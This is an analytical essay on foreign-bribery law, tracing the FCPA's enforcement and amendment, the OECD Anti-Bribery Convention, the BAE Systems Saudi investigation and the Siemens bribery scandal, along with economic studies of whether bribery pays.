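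When American companies competed with each other abroad between 1977 and 1997, the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act covered them all, so a company faced the ban alone only if its rivals were foreign. In July 1983 the Justice Department described 70 investigations to Congress in a letter reproduced in *Dingell Request for DOJ Closing Memoranda in Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Cases* (McConnell, 1983). The alleged briber had only American competitors in 21 of them, only foreign competitors in four, and both in 13. In most of the rest, the Department did not know about the competition or there was none. A report on 54 investigations two years earlier, some of which were the same cases, showed a similar pattern, with 13 cases involving only American rivals and three involving only foreign ones, according to Multinational Monitor's *U.S. Companies Outbribe Each Other Overseas* (1982).

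These files support what Eckhardt told the House in 1977, that American companies were often bribing to beat each other. They are weaker evidence of how much business American companies lost because of the ban. Many of the allegations investigated never led to a prosecution, and they concern contracts for which American companies allegedly paid bribes. The Act's critics had in mind a company that refused to bribe and lost to a French bidder, and that company would not appear in the files.

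### A seldom-enforced law

Every estimate for this period is flawed because the government hardly enforced the Act. Between September 1981 and July 1983, the Justice Department brought nine cases, three of them against one man and a single company, and closed 50 investigations. Rose-Ackerman and Hunt cite a finding that in the Act's first 28 years, the Department and the SEC together typically started two or three cases a year, and fines seldom exceeded $1 million. The deliberate under-enforcement that Brewster describes lasted until a treaty bound other countries.

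This makes a finding of no effect hard to interpret. If companies expected no punishment and went on bribing, Graham's unchanged market shares are no evidence of how much business they would have lost by stopping. The GAO survey suggests that many did change their behaviour. About 90 percent of respondents had written codes covering the misuse of company funds, and more than three-quarters of those that had reviewed their audit and control procedures because of the Act had made changes. But nobody observed the bribes, so we can't tell how much of the market American firms kept by competing honestly and how much by continuing to pay.

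The sharp fall that Hines found is also puzzling, because two or three cases a year seem too few to drive American business out of whole countries unless executives feared prosecution much more than the record justified. They may have done. The SEC's chairman said in January 1981 that the Act had caused anxieties without equal in his experience, among people of the utmost good faith. Fear of an unclear law, the new accounting controls and the embarrassment of exposure could all have made companies cautious without many trials. Even so, the weak enforcement is a reason to suspect that something other than the Act caused part of the fall.

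### Attempts to weaken the Act

The 1979 task force had proposed to weaken the Act drastically and end the SEC's role in enforcing it. Someone leaked the draft, Democrats in the House objected, and the task force dropped the idea. The Reagan administration was more sympathetic to business, and in 1981 Senator John Chafee introduced a bill, S. 708, that would have met most of the complaints. It would have abolished the "reason to know" rule and left enforcement of the bribery provisions to the Justice Department alone. The accounting rules would have covered only sums large enough to matter to a company's finances as a whole. Scantlebury, who supported other parts of the bill, warned that this threshold would be quite high for many large companies. Such a company could have kept a considerable bribe off its books without breaking those rules.

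Business leaders testified in favour of the bill. An executive of Ingersoll-Rand, a machinery maker, wanted the president to be able to suspend the ban on bribery altogether. The bill's text, printed as *Appendix II* (1982) in a Syracuse University law journal, includes a finding that corrupt payments demand "an international approach". The Senate passed the bill on a voice vote in November 1981, but Representative Timothy Wirth, whose subcommittee had jurisdiction in the House, refused to send the proposals to the floor. The Senate bill came back in 1983 as S. 414, according to *Amending the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (1984), a law-review article. Supporters in the House then tried to get around Wirth by attaching amendments to trade legislation in another committee.

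Gutterman builds on her account of the 1977 vote to explain why a well-organised lobby with White House support achieved so little. She argues that politicians have to give public reasons for what they do, and they still had none for allowing bribery. Repealing the ban was, in her phrase, "easier done than said". The hearings support her argument well. Chafee kept insisting that he did not condone bribery, and an Enserch Corporation executive opened his testimony by stating for the record that his company did not favour it. William Brock, Reagan's trade representative, called the subject a political "hot potato".

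Shame cannot fully explain why the Act survived, because the Senate passed Chafee's bill. Senators who would never have voted to permit bribery were willing to vote to clarify the law. The bill failed in the House, where a few determined committee chairmen opposed it. Weak enforcement probably also helped the Act survive, since companies that saw little risk of prosecution had less reason to spend years fighting for repeal.

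Congress finally amended the Act in 1988, in six pages of a trade law about four hundred pages long. Until then, a small payment to speed up a customs form had been legal if it went to a clerk but not if it went to his superior. The new exception for facilitating payments depended on what the official did, not on his rank. Rose-Ackerman and Hunt think the change mostly reflected what prosecutors were already doing.

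Companies could also now defend a payment as lawful under the written law of the official's country, or as a reasonable and genuine expense, such as the cost of flying an official in to see a product demonstrated. The defence based on local law was of limited use. In 54 of the 70 investigations that McConnell described, the alleged payment was illegal where the company made it, and in the other 16 the Department did not know whether it was.

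Congress replaced "reason to know" with a requirement that the company knew what its agent would do, but added language to cover executives who deliberately avoided finding out. It limited criminal penalties under the accounting rules to people who knowingly broke them. The business lobby had also wanted Congress to end the SEC's role, raise the accounting threshold and let the president suspend the ban, but Congress did none of these.

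The provision that did the most to address the complaint about uneven rules required the president to negotiate an agreement within the OECD and report back to Congress. The United Nations had already tried for years to produce one and failed. The American government kept its own ban while it sought a common rule, which took almost ten years to secure.

### What the cost does not settle

The evidence from these twenty years suggests that the ban imposed a real cost, mainly on large companies and particularly in aircraft and construction, but one too small to show in American trade as a whole. The evidence is not strong, because the United States rarely enforced the law, and a strictly enforced ban might have cost much more. An industry's average can also hide severe losses at particular companies.

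Even if a company could prove that refusing to bribe would cost it a tenth of its sales, it would have shown only that the rule was expensive to follow, which is true of many rules that companies have no right to break. Whether it may match its rivals' bribes also depends on how those bribes affect other people, such as the taxpayers who pay an inflated price for a road. None of these studies measured what American bribes cost the countries whose officials took them, so even a perfect estimate of lost exports would provide only half of the comparison. It would also leave open whether a company may harm others to avoid a loss of its own.

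## The OECD Convention and the attempt to bind every exporter

When a rule puts one country's companies at a disadvantage, that country can drop the rule or persuade other countries to adopt it. American businesses pushed for the first option in the 1980s with little success. In 1988, Congress amended the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act and directed the president to pursue the second.

Griffith and Lee (2019) argue in *Toward an Interest Group Theory of Foreign Anti-Corruption Laws* that business interests explain both efforts. American multinationals would have preferred no ban at all. Since repeal was politically impossible, they wanted weak enforcement at home and the same ban on their foreign competitors. The complaint about uneven rules, once an argument against the FCPA, became an argument for a treaty.

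### Twenty years of refusals

In 1975, before the FCPA existed, the Senate unanimously urged the executive branch to raise bribery with trading partners. American negotiators tried to include it in the Tokyo Round of trade talks, but other governments would not treat corruption as a trade issue. Talks at the United Nations stalled over Cold War divisions and apartheid South Africa. In 1976 OECD members agreed to a general statement against bribery but would go no further.

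American companies also tried to curb bribery through private contracts. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business association in Paris, published anti-bribery commitments that companies could include in them. According to Griffith and Lee, companies from other countries routinely declined because they knew they had an advantage over their American rivals. We would expect the same refusal in the example of two bidders and one contract from a firm that faces little or no penalty.

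Many exporting governments also helped pay for foreign bribes by making them tax-deductible business expenses, so the American complaint was plainly justified on this point. *The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention* (D'Souza 2009) lists Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Iceland, Norway and Sweden among the countries that allowed the deduction. *Multilateral Cooperation to Combat Corruption* (Windsor and Getz 2000) counts about fourteen European countries affected by the OECD's call to end the practice. A company taxed at 40 percent that deducts a €1 million bribe shifts €400,000 of the cost to taxpayers at home.

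In March 1989 the American government proposed that OECD members bind themselves to punish their own companies and citizens for foreign bribery. Five years later the OECD adopted a recommendation that urged members to take "effective measures" but did not oblige them to make foreign bribery a crime. Members did not agree to negotiate a treaty until May 1997, and they finished it within the year.

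D'Souza, drawing on earlier scholarship, gives several reasons for the sudden speed. Large American companies had given up hope of repeal and were lobbying for a worldwide ban. Bribery scandals in Europe and the campaigns of Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation founded in 1993, had made the European public less tolerant of bribery. Developing countries were complaining about the bribes that powerful foreign companies offered their officials.

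Governments could join the OECD Convention without agreeing on why bribery was wrong. Its preamble mentions moral concerns, damage to good government and distorted competition in the same sentence. Windsor and Getz describe the treaty as calculated behaviour rather than a shared moral commitment, and compare such arrangements to the rule that everyone drives on the same side of the road. That comparison leaves out the incentive to cheat. Nobody gains by driving on the opposite side from everyone else, but a country can gain a good deal by letting its companies bribe while everyone else's stay honest. A treaty on bribery therefore needs someone to check that the parties comply.

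During the negotiations, Germany, France, Japan and Britain all worried that ratifying early would put them at a disadvantage in trade. The United States had made the same complaint about these countries for the previous twenty years. The negotiators therefore delayed the treaty's entry into force until ratification by five of the ten largest exporters that together accounted for at least 60 percent of the ten's combined exports. This meant that no government had to go first and hope that others would follow. Countries signed the treaty in December 1997, and it came into force on February 15, 1999.

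But the threshold counted only ratifications. A government could pass the required law and never enforce it, so its companies would still face an expected penalty close to zero.

### The offence, Article 5 and peer review

Each party must make foreign bribery a crime but can fit the offence into its own criminal law, so penalties differ. In 2009, according to D'Souza, an individual convicted in Japan faced at most three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yen, then roughly $30,000, while France and Australia allowed sentences of ten years. The treaty covers those who give bribes and leaves the officials who take them to their own countries' laws.

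Article 5 of the OECD Convention addresses the risk that countries will be lenient with their own exporters. It leaves investigation and prosecution to each country's normal rules, but forbids them from being influenced by "national economic interest", the possible effect on relations with another state, or the identity of the people or companies involved. The official commentaries accept that prosecutors have discretion over which cases to bring, as long as they use it for professional and not political reasons. A prosecutor may drop a case because the evidence is weak, but Article 5 in effect rules out the level-playing-field argument that a conviction would help a foreign rival win the next contract.

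The parties enforce the Convention by examining one another through the Working Group on Bribery, where every party has a seat. In the early reviews, they checked whether each country had passed an adequate law and then how it applied that law. The current round, Phase 4, focuses on enforcement and each country's particular problems, according to the OECD. Reviews are compulsory, the reports are public, and the country under review cannot veto the findings.

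The Working Group cannot fine anyone, however. When a party falls short, the group can issue a press release or send a high-level mission, as the OECD's *Working Group on Bribery* explains. A meeting in March 2025 shows how mild the pressure can be. Denmark had been late with two follow-up reports. It apologised, and the group agreed to invite its ambassador to the next meeting, according to a summary by the OECD (2025). At the same meeting, other parties expressed concern about the American pause in enforcement. Embarrassment may well move a government that cares about its reputation and has little at stake in a case, but it is a weak incentive when a large export order is at stake.

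### The FCPA reaches foreign rivals

The treaty also led Congress to amend the FCPA in 1998. The amendments extended the law to Americans who arranged a bribe entirely from abroad and to foreigners who did anything on American territory to further one. They also removed a rule that had shielded foreign employees of American companies from criminal penalties. Griffith and Lee note that prosecutors came to rely on slight connections to the United States, such as a payment that passed through an American bank.

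The amendments may have mattered as much to the level-playing-field argument as the treaty did. Before them, an American company that lost business because a European rival paid a bribe could usually only hope that the rival's own government would act. The amendments sometimes allowed American prosecutors to charge the rival themselves. Brewster argues that this made vigorous enforcement politically possible, because a government that also prosecutes foreign competitors is harder to accuse of putting its own industry at a disadvantage.

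Griffith and Lee think it also changed what foreign companies wanted. A German multinational that faced prosecution in the United States had to stop bribing, and then began losing business to smaller German or regional competitors with no American ties. It now had the same complaint as American companies in 1977, and the same reason to want its own government to enforce the law on everyone. They conclude that the best way to make a country enforce its ban is to prosecute its companies.

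Acorn and Allen, in *Transnational Legal Spillover*, tested that conclusion and found little support for it. An American case against a foreign company may make a single case in the company's home country more likely, but the effect does not last. Once they controlled for how much each country exports to corrupt markets, American enforcement no longer predicted even a first case at home. Countries whose companies sell a lot in corrupt markets have more bribery to prosecute, so they also attract more American attention. Griffith and Lee may still be right about some countries, but prosecuting another country's companies does not seem to be a reliable way to get that country to prosecute them itself.

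### BAE Systems and the Saudi threat

Britain soon faced a case in which enforcing the law could be very expensive. From 1985 it sold Saudi Arabia Tornado and Hawk aircraft and other equipment worth tens of billions of pounds, under agreements known as Al-Yamamah. The main contractor was the company now called BAE Systems. In 2004 the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes complex fraud and corruption, began investigating allegations that BAE had made corrupt payments connected to the sales. BAE denied wrongdoing.

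In late 2005, when investigators demanded details of payments to agents, BAE's lawyers asked the Attorney General to stop the inquiry. They argued that continuing would harm relations with Saudi Arabia and cost Britain what they called its largest export contract in a decade. Article 5 of the OECD Convention says neither consideration may influence an investigation, and the inquiry continued.

The following year, investigators were close to obtaining records from Swiss banks. Saudi representatives then warned that their country would abandon a planned purchase of Typhoon fighters and end its close cooperation with Britain on intelligence unless the inquiry stopped. The British ambassador told Robert Wardle, the director of the Serious Fraud Office, that lives in Britain were at risk. On December 14, 2006, Wardle dropped the Saudi investigation. He said he had acted to protect national and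 international security and had given no weight to commercial or economic interests.

Two campaign groups, Corner House Research and the Campaign Against Arms Trade, challenged the decision. The High Court ruled in April 2008 that Wardle had unlawfully given in to a threat, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously reversed that ruling in July. The Lords held that Wardle's legal discretion was wide enough to allow his choice, but did not rule on whether he had chosen well. They also did not settle what Article 5 means, which did not affect the result because Wardle had testified that he would have stopped the investigation even if the treaty forbade it.

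Article 5 doesn't mention national security, and the two sides drew opposite conclusions from the omission. The government argued that a treaty about bribery could not have been meant to make a country accept a greater risk of terrorist attacks. The opposing argument is that the article rules out considering effects on "relations with another State", which include a threat to withdraw cooperation. If such threats justify stopping an investigation, Article 5 protects only cases in which the bribed official's government has nothing the prosecutor's country needs. This objection seems to me decisive about what the article must do to work, but it does not show that Wardle had a better option that December, since he could not test whether the threat was genuine.

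Saudi Arabia ordered 72 Typhoons in September 2007, for about £4.4 billion. The order does not prove that money was the real motive, but outsiders cannot tell how much commercial and security concerns each influenced the decision. The same Saudi warning contained a commercial threat, which Wardle had to ignore under Article 5, and a security threat, which he thought he could consider.

The case also showed that a common ban on bribery does not stop a customer from punishing whichever government enforces it, an unfairness the treaty does not address. Newspapers reported at the time that Saudi Arabia might buy the French Rafale instead. France was also a party to the treaty, so its manufacturer was under the same ban. But France could have sold the Rafale without paying a bribe, because it was not the country investigating.

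American prosecutors took up part of the case that Britain had declined to pursue. In March 2010, more than three years after Britain's decision, BAE pleaded guilty in Washington to conspiracy to defraud the United States and paid a $400 million fine. The charge rested on false statements about its anti-bribery controls and on breaches of arms-export rules. It was not a bribery charge, although the court papers described substantial benefits that BAE had provided to a Saudi official with influence over the fighter purchases.

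The Working Group could only criticise, and in October 2008 it published a harsh report on Britain's failure to modernise its bribery law. In 2010 Parliament passed the Bribery Act, which is stricter than the FCPA in some respects. Peer pressure probably helped to change the law, but it did not lead Britain to reopen the Saudi investigation.

### What happened to trade and investment

If the treaty worked, exporters that it newly covered should have lost some of the business that bribes had been winning them. D'Souza looked for this in trade between 143 exporting and 155 importing countries from 1992 to 2006. In simplified form, her preferred equation is

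log of exports = δ × (treaty in force in the exporting country × corruption in the importing country) + controls.

The treaty term switches from 0 to 1 when the exporter's new law takes effect, and the corruption score dates from before the treaty. A negative δ means exporters shifted away from corrupt countries after their own bans began. The controls allow for the usual level of trade between each pair of countries and for anything that affected all of one country's exports or imports in a given year. A debt crisis in a corrupt country could have misled Hines in his study of the FCPA, but it would not by itself produce the result here, because it would reduce that country's imports from treaty and non-treaty exporters alike.

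She found that exports to a more corrupt country fell by 5.6 percent relative to exports to a country one standard deviation less corrupt. One standard deviation was about the difference in corruption between Croatia and Italy at the time. The treaty had no detectable effect on total exports. Scandinavian exporters showed no significant change, while those from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union showed a large one, as one would expect if companies used to bribery at home had also bribed more abroad.

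The fall was much larger for standardised goods sold on exchanges (13.1 percent) than for specialised products (3.3 percent). D'Souza offers two explanations. An official who wants a bribe can easily buy grain or copper from someone else, but may have no substitute for a particular turbine, so its maker can stop bribing and keep the sale. Alternatively, a bribe is easier to hide in the price of a turbine than in the price of copper, so the turbine maker may have gone on paying. We cannot tell from the trade figures whether companies selling specialised products stopped bribing or hid their bribes.

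They also can't show who took over the lost sales. The treaty gave American business what it had asked for if American exporters picked them up, but if the sales went to exporters from countries outside the treaty, European companies would also have faced the disadvantage American companies already had. D'Souza's method could not detect an American gain directly, because the United States banned foreign bribery throughout the period she studied.

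Two later studies examined the enforcement of anti-bribery laws rather than their passage. Paulus, Baxa and Michalíková (2020), using trade among 132 countries, found that enforcement reduced exports to countries much more corrupt than the exporter. Basarikkasap (2024) also found that enforcement could reduce exports, particularly when the sample excluded the United States, the most active enforcer. These results make the fear of lost trade more credible than Carter's claim that companies didn't need bribes to compete. However, some of the lost exports were sales that the exporter could make only by bribing, and the treaty was meant to prevent those.

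Investment followed a similar pattern. Cuervo-Cazurra found that American investors retreated from corrupt countries after the treaty, as did investors from the other countries that implemented it. He argued that companies find ways around a ban until it covers everyone, and then take it seriously. His finding is the best evidence that a common rule can achieve what unilateral restraint cannot. But his data covered only seven years, and American enforcement was about to become much tougher, so it is difficult to separate the effect of rivals' obligations from that of executives' fear of prosecution.

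The study by Christensen and colleagues helps with that problem, because foreign companies reacted to the later rise in American enforcement at least as strongly as American ones did. The FCPA's accounting rules were important to that rise. A prosecutor who charges a company with bribery has to prove corrupt intent, but the SEC can bring a civil case over a listed foreign company's false books without proving it. The playing field between American firms and large foreign firms with American listings therefore did become more level, though American prosecutors seem to have done more to level it than the treaty's other parties did.

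### A survey of bribery in Vietnam

Exports and investment are indirect evidence about bribery, since a company can sell less without paying fewer bribes. Jensen and Malesky (2017), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, tried to measure bribery directly by surveying foreign companies in Vietnam. But a ban gives companies a reason to lie about bribery as well as a reason to stop, so a fall in admitted bribes might mean only that more companies were keeping quiet.

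They dealt with this through a list experiment. Researchers split respondents at random into two groups and show each group a list of activities. The lists are identical except that one also includes paying a bribe. Respondents say how many of the activities apply to them, but not which ones. If the group with the shorter list reports an average of 2.0 activities and the other group reports 2.2, the difference implies that about 20 percent paid bribes, without any individual company having admitted it.

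Jensen and Malesky compared companies from treaty countries with other companies before and after 2010, when the Working Group began a round of reviews that put more weight on enforcement. Bribery fell sharply among the companies from treaty countries. It also rose about as sharply among the others, which nobody had predicted.

That rise complicates the usual way of measuring a policy's effect, which is to subtract the change in an untreated group from the change in a treated one. If bribery fell from 20 to 10 percent among treaty companies and rose from 20 to 30 percent among an equal number of others, the treaty would appear to have reduced bribery by 20 percentage points, even though as many companies would be paying bribes as before. D'Souza's estimates have the same weakness, as she acknowledges, because the exporters she uses for comparison may have gained from the treaty.

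In a later summary, Jensen and Malesky offer several explanations for the rise among companies outside the treaty. Bribery may have been increasing throughout Vietnam, in which case the treaty did not cause the rise and the fall among treaty companies is more impressive. Officials may have demanded more from these outside companies to make up for lost income. Or the treaty may have driven some investors out, leaving less competition and larger profits for those willing to pay bribes. Jensen and Malesky conclude that the treaty reduced bribery by the companies it covered, but that its effect on bribery overall is unknown.

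Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021) call this shift "regulatory leakage", in which a rule reduces a behaviour among those it covers but increases it among others. They built a game-theoretic model in which companies decide whether to enter a market as well as whether to bribe, and compared its predictions with the Vietnamese surveys. The Duke Center for International Development's *Did OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery* describes the rise in bribery among companies outside the convention as large enough to cancel the fall among those it covers. Arbatskaya and Mialon's contest model also predicts such a shift when a ban covers only the stronger bidder.

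Of all the evidence on the treaty, the Vietnamese results give the most support to the claim that refusing to bribe changes nothing. But they come from one country, where companies from outside the treaty were numerous enough to make up for the bribes that others stopped paying. Where every serious bidder comes from a country that enforces the ban, officials have no one else to ask for bribes, and the same restraint should reduce bribery. The results are therefore a better argument for extending the treaty than for abandoning it.

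### Who enforces the ban, and who is outside it

By the end of 2024, the parties had convicted or otherwise sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings, and had imposed another 201 sanctions in civil and administrative proceedings (OECD, *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting international corruption*, 2026). Across all the parties, that averages about twelve companies a year in criminal proceedings.

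Sixteen of the 46 parties had never reported a sanction. This is probably an improvement, since Griffith and Lee reported that 23 of 43 parties had not brought a prosecution as of 2017. A blank record does not always mean neglect, because a small country whose companies rarely sell in corrupt markets may have had few cases to bring. Belgium's record is harder to excuse, as Belga News Agency's *OECD: Belgium must strengthen fight against foreign bribery* reports that the country had convicted five individuals and sanctioned no companies since its review in 2013. Across all parties, new criminal sanctions against individuals have also fallen, from roughly 30 a year between 1999 and 2021 to about 22 a year since.

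Membership is still growing, but China and India remain outside. Ukraine completed the legal steps to join in December 2026, according to *Ukraine joins OECD anti-bribery pact* (Mukhina 2026), and Indonesia, Mauritius and Thailand asked to join in 2025. D'Souza wrote in 2009 that the treaty covered countries with over 75 percent of world exports. The OECD now puts the share at just over two-thirds, even though the treaty has more members. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but China's growth as an exporter would produce such a decline. China made foreign bribery a crime in 2011, and the United Nations Convention against Corruption, a broader treaty of 2003, requires its parties to do the same. But China has avoided the Working Group's reviews of whether it enforces its law.

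The field is therefore more level in some markets than in others. For large airliners, the business in which Lockheed paid its bribes, the main sellers are now Boeing and Airbus, and both come from countries that have joined the treaty. In 2020 Airbus agreed to pay about €3.6 billion to settle bribery investigations by France, Britain and the United States, so Boeing could not easily claim that its rival went unpunished. An American contractor bidding against a Chinese state-owned company for a port or a railway could make that claim much more credibly, and its German and French competitors now could too.

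## Siemens: bribery as company practice, its price, and firms that refused together

Germany joined the OECD Convention and made foreign bribery a crime in February 1999. On the day Germany ratified the treaty, the chief executive of Siemens, the Munich engineering company, expressed concern about the number of criminal investigations into the company's people. He added that the board might also be liable and should take "protective measures". Siemens kept bribing officials on a large scale until police raided its offices in November 2006. The case that followed shows in unusual detail how a large exporter paid bribes and how its staff justified them.

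### How Siemens paid

The SEC's *Complaint* (2008) counts at least 4,283 bribes to foreign officials, worth about $1.4 billion, between March 2001 and September 2007, or nearly two a day. The count starts when Siemens listed its shares in New York because that brought the company under the FCPA. The Justice Department charged that Siemens had moved $1.36 billion through the same kinds of channels, and that $805.5 million of this was meant at least partly for officials. Siemens (2008) repeated those figures in its own statement. The company pleaded guilty to the Department's charges but neither admitted nor denied the SEC's, so $805.5 million is the safer figure.

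The SEC divided its total by method:

| Channel | Amount | How it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Consultants and go-betweens | $982.7 million | Contracts for advice, much of which nobody gave |
| Slush funds | $211 million | Bank accounts in the names of employees, outsiders or shell companies |
| Cash | $160.4 million | Withdrawals from company cash desks, sometimes carried abroad in suitcases |
| Internal accounts | $16.2 million | Accounts meant for dealings between Siemens companies |
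| Other schemes | $25.3 million | Sham supplier contracts and write-offs |

In Israel, Siemens paid about $20 million to a director of the state electricity company through a supposed power-plant consultant that was actually a clothing company in Hong Kong. Managers approved some payments by signing Post-it notes, which they could peel off if anyone later examined the file.

### New rules and old habits

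Before 1999, when foreign bribes were still tax-deductible, Siemens entered them on its cost sheets as *nützliche Aufwendungen* ("useful expenditures"), a term from tax law. Employees could withdraw up to a million euros at a time from the company's cash desks. The 1999 ban on foreign bribery made this riskier, and over the following years managers relied less on cash and more on consultants, whose contracts at least looked legitimate.

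The company's rules changed slowly. In April 2000, the general counsel proposed a company-wide list of consultants and a committee to review them, but the board rejected the idea. Siemens issued non-binding recommendations on consultants in 2002. When it introduced compulsory rules in June 2005, some managers got around them by calling their consultants "agents". Siemens also required two signatures on important documents, but this sometimes helped the people paying bribes, because each signatory could claim to have relied on the other.

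Until late 2006, the central compliance office had a part-time head and five or six other lawyers, in a company of about 475,000 people. It also had to defend Siemens against bribery allegations. Punishment was rare and mild. After prosecutors in Milan uncovered about €6 million in bribes to officials of Enel, a partly state-owned energy company, two of the managers responsible took early retirement with full benefits, and their division's finance chief left with €1.8 million. When an internal auditor questioned the use of internal accounts in 2004, Siemens assigned him "special projects" to do from home until he left the following year.

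Munich prosecutors blamed the board for raising sales targets year after year without making clear that staff should give up business they could win only by bribing. According to the American charges, it was the summer of 2004 before any board member told a large group of managers that Siemens would give up orders to avoid bribery. Under the ban, the company could be punished for bribery, but a manager could still reasonably expect more trouble for missing his target than for paying a bribe.

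### Siekaczek's defence

Reinhard Siekaczek, an accountant in the telecommunications division, ran one of the largest bribery funds. He told Schubert and Miller (2008, *At Siemens, Bribery Was Just a Line Item*) that he had overseen a budget of $40 million to $50 million a year from 2002 to 2006. Five executives asked him at a Bavarian restaurant in late 2002 to take charge of the money because they trusted him not to steal it. He said they all knew the payments were illegal.

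Siekaczek justified the bribes as a way of protecting jobs. "It was about keeping the business unit alive", he said, and he believed that without the bribes the company would have lost contracts and faced ruin. His argument depends on Siemens being unable to win those contracts honestly, presumably because rivals would pay if it did not. Siemens stated this assumption about rivals when it explained why bribery had continued after 1999, writing that changes in the law had not ended "what many believed was widespread corruption by competitors".

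As with Lockheed, there is much better evidence that people at Siemens believed this than that it was true. The filings describe the company's own payments in detail but contain little about other bidders' payments. Schubert and Miller note that losing bidders seldom protest formally, so it is hard even to identify them. Some rivals surely paid bribes. But in July 2005, two board members received a memorandum comparing Siemens's compliance programme with that of General Electric, which competed with it in power plants and medical scanners. General Electric had 300 staff handling complaints about misconduct. This should have made the board doubt that bribery was simply how the industry worked, though it does not prove that General Electric never paid a bribe.

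Several of the payments also had little to do with matching rivals:

- In Moscow, Siemens had a competitor for a traffic-control contract submit an inflated bid, and rewarded it with about $800,000 of overpriced work. The rival was helping Siemens to win.
- In Mexico, Siemens paid about $2.6 million through a consultant to help settle claims for cost overruns on refineries it was already modernising, so there was no competitor to beat.
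- In Argentina, it paid bribes to win a $1 billion contract for identity cards, and more when a new government threatened to cancel it. The government cancelled the contract anyway in May 2001. Siemens later paid another $23 million after people demanded the bribes it had promised and threatened its employees.

The Argentine threats make those last payments look partly like extortion, but the demands arose from Siemens's own earlier promises.

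Siekaczek's fear for the company was exaggerated. Siemens had revenue of more than €87 billion in the 2006 financial year and operated in 190 countries. His fear for his own division was more reasonable, since the division accounted for more than $800 million of the $1.4 billion in bribes and may have depended on them. Yet the bribes did not save it, and by 2008 Siemens no longer made communications networks.

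At least some employees could refuse to pay bribes. A senior manager in the medical division approved 26 improper payments connected with sales in China, then stopped because he worried about what would happen to his family if he went to prison. He still refused when the division's finance chief pressed him to continue. The risk to himself changed his mind, whatever Siemens's competitors were doing.

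### The penalties and the years after

In December 2008, Siemens agreed to pay a $450 million fine to the Justice Department and to give up $350 million in profits to the SEC. It also agreed to pay about $569 million to prosecutors in Munich, who had already fined it about $285 million in 2007, according to the SEC (2008). These penalties totaled about $1.65 billion. Internal investigations and reforms cost another $1 billion or more. The chief executive resigned in 2007, and a German court gave Siekaczek two years' probation and a fine of about $150,000.

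Prosecutors let Siemens plead guilty to accounting offences rather than bribery because it had cooperated and because a bribery conviction would have barred it from American government contracts. The Siemens case was the first in which two countries announced parallel settlements over foreign bribery. The OECD has since counted 31 coordinated cases up to March 2026, with penalties of more than $33.7 billion in 2024 dollars, according to the Anti-Corruption Portal's *Co-ordinated Sanctioning in Foreign Bribery Cases*. American authorities took part in all of them.

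Siemens paid bribes for decades and may well have come out ahead over the whole period, even after the penalties. The SEC identified 332 projects and sales with some American connection, on which the company earned over $1.1 billion in profit. The payments described for these deals come to roughly $200 million, or about one dollar for every five dollars of profit. The penalties alone exceeded all of that profit, but this comparison leaves out profits from later deals without an American connection and from the 1990s, when employees withdrew more than a billion euros from secret accounts for questionable purposes.

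Siemens also did well after it stopped paying bribes. Peter Solmssen, who became general counsel during the clean-up, said in a radio interview published by KRWG that the company had reached record market share and record profits. He was defending his own reforms, and he agreed that it helped that Siemens sold products, such as locomotives, that few other companies could make. The rising profits make it hard to believe that honesty would have ruined Siemens, but they don't show how many contracts it lost by refusing to bribe, because it might have earned even more by continuing undetected.

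### What firms gain from bribes

Judging whether bribery usually pays requires evidence from more than one company. In *Foreign Bribery*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin studied all 143 foreign bribery cases that American authorities had brought against publicly traded companies. They found that the average project won with a bribe was worth the bribe when the company decided to pay it, even after allowing for the penalties, except at companies that had also committed accounting fraud. In an earlier version, *The Impact of Anti-Bribery Enforcement Actions on Targeted Firms* (2012), they found that even companies that were caught at least broke even on average and suffered almost no loss of reputation.

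These results depend on how likely a company is to be caught, which Karpoff and his colleagues had to estimate with a model because nobody can observe it directly. By their calculation, penalties would have to be about nine times larger to deter bribery if detection stayed as rare as it is. The Global Anticorruption Blog's *Should FCPA Sanctions Be Nine Times Larger?* examines the proposal to raise them that much. Suppose a bribe brings in a profit of 90 and carries a one-in-ten chance of a penalty of 100. The expected penalty is 10, far less than the profit. The government could make the bribe unprofitable by raising the penalty above 900, or by catching more than nine in ten of the companies that pay such bribes.

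If the estimate is even roughly right, it weakens the claim that companies would stop bribing if their rivals stopped. In the earlier example of two bidders, that claim is true of a firm only if its expected penalty is between 3 and 8. A ninth of the 8 needed to deter the firm whatever its rival does is less than 1, so the firm would gain by bribing even if its rival were honest. The example is much simpler than a real tender, but it suggests that many companies that said they were only matching their rivals would have had a reason to bribe anyway.

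Stephen Cheung, Raghavendra Rau and Aris Stouraitis used stock prices to estimate what firms gained from bribery. *How much do firms pay as bribes and what benefits do they get?* (2012) covers 166 prominent cases from 1971 to 2007, in which 107 listed firms bribed officials in 52 countries. They measured how much each firm's market value rose, beyond what the wider market would explain, when it announced the contract it had won by bribery, and then subtracted the bribe. The published version, *What Determines the Return to Bribery?*, reports that each additional dollar of bribe was associated with $6 to $9 more in company value. For the median firm, however, the costs of later being caught cancelled nearly all of the gain.

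Cheung and his colleagues interpret the $6 to $9 as a sign that officials charge more for more valuable contracts, so a company should not conclude that doubling its bribe would double its profit. The Global Anticorruption Blog's *Does Bribery Pay?* points out that they also assume the company would not have won without paying. Lockheed's chairman had made the same assumption. In the two-bidder example, a firm that bribes against an honest rival ends up with 8, but an honest bid would have been worth 5 on average, so only 3 of the 8 is due to the bribe.

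Both studies can include only discovered bribes, which could bias the results in either direction. Companies that hide their bribes well may keep the profits and never pay a penalty, so the discovered cases would understate the gains from bribery. But investigators and journalists may be more likely to find large bribes for valuable contracts, which would overstate the typical gain. Failed bribes are also easy to miss. Siemens paid about $140,000 while pursuing a mobile-network contract in Vietnam and lost the tender. Cheung's method requires a contract announcement, so it would leave that bribe out. If a bribe of 1 won a contract worth 8 only half the time, a study of winning bids would show a gain of 8 per bribe when the true average was 4.

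These studies also do not measure the return on matching competitors' bribes, because they do not establish whether the losing bidders paid too. If the losing bidders did pay, some of the apparent profit was only what a company needed to avoid falling behind. Even so, bribery often seems to have been profitable for shareholders, and the results are enough to reject the idea that it is usually bad business. A company's own interest is therefore a poor safeguard when enforcement is weak.

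### Agreeing not to pay

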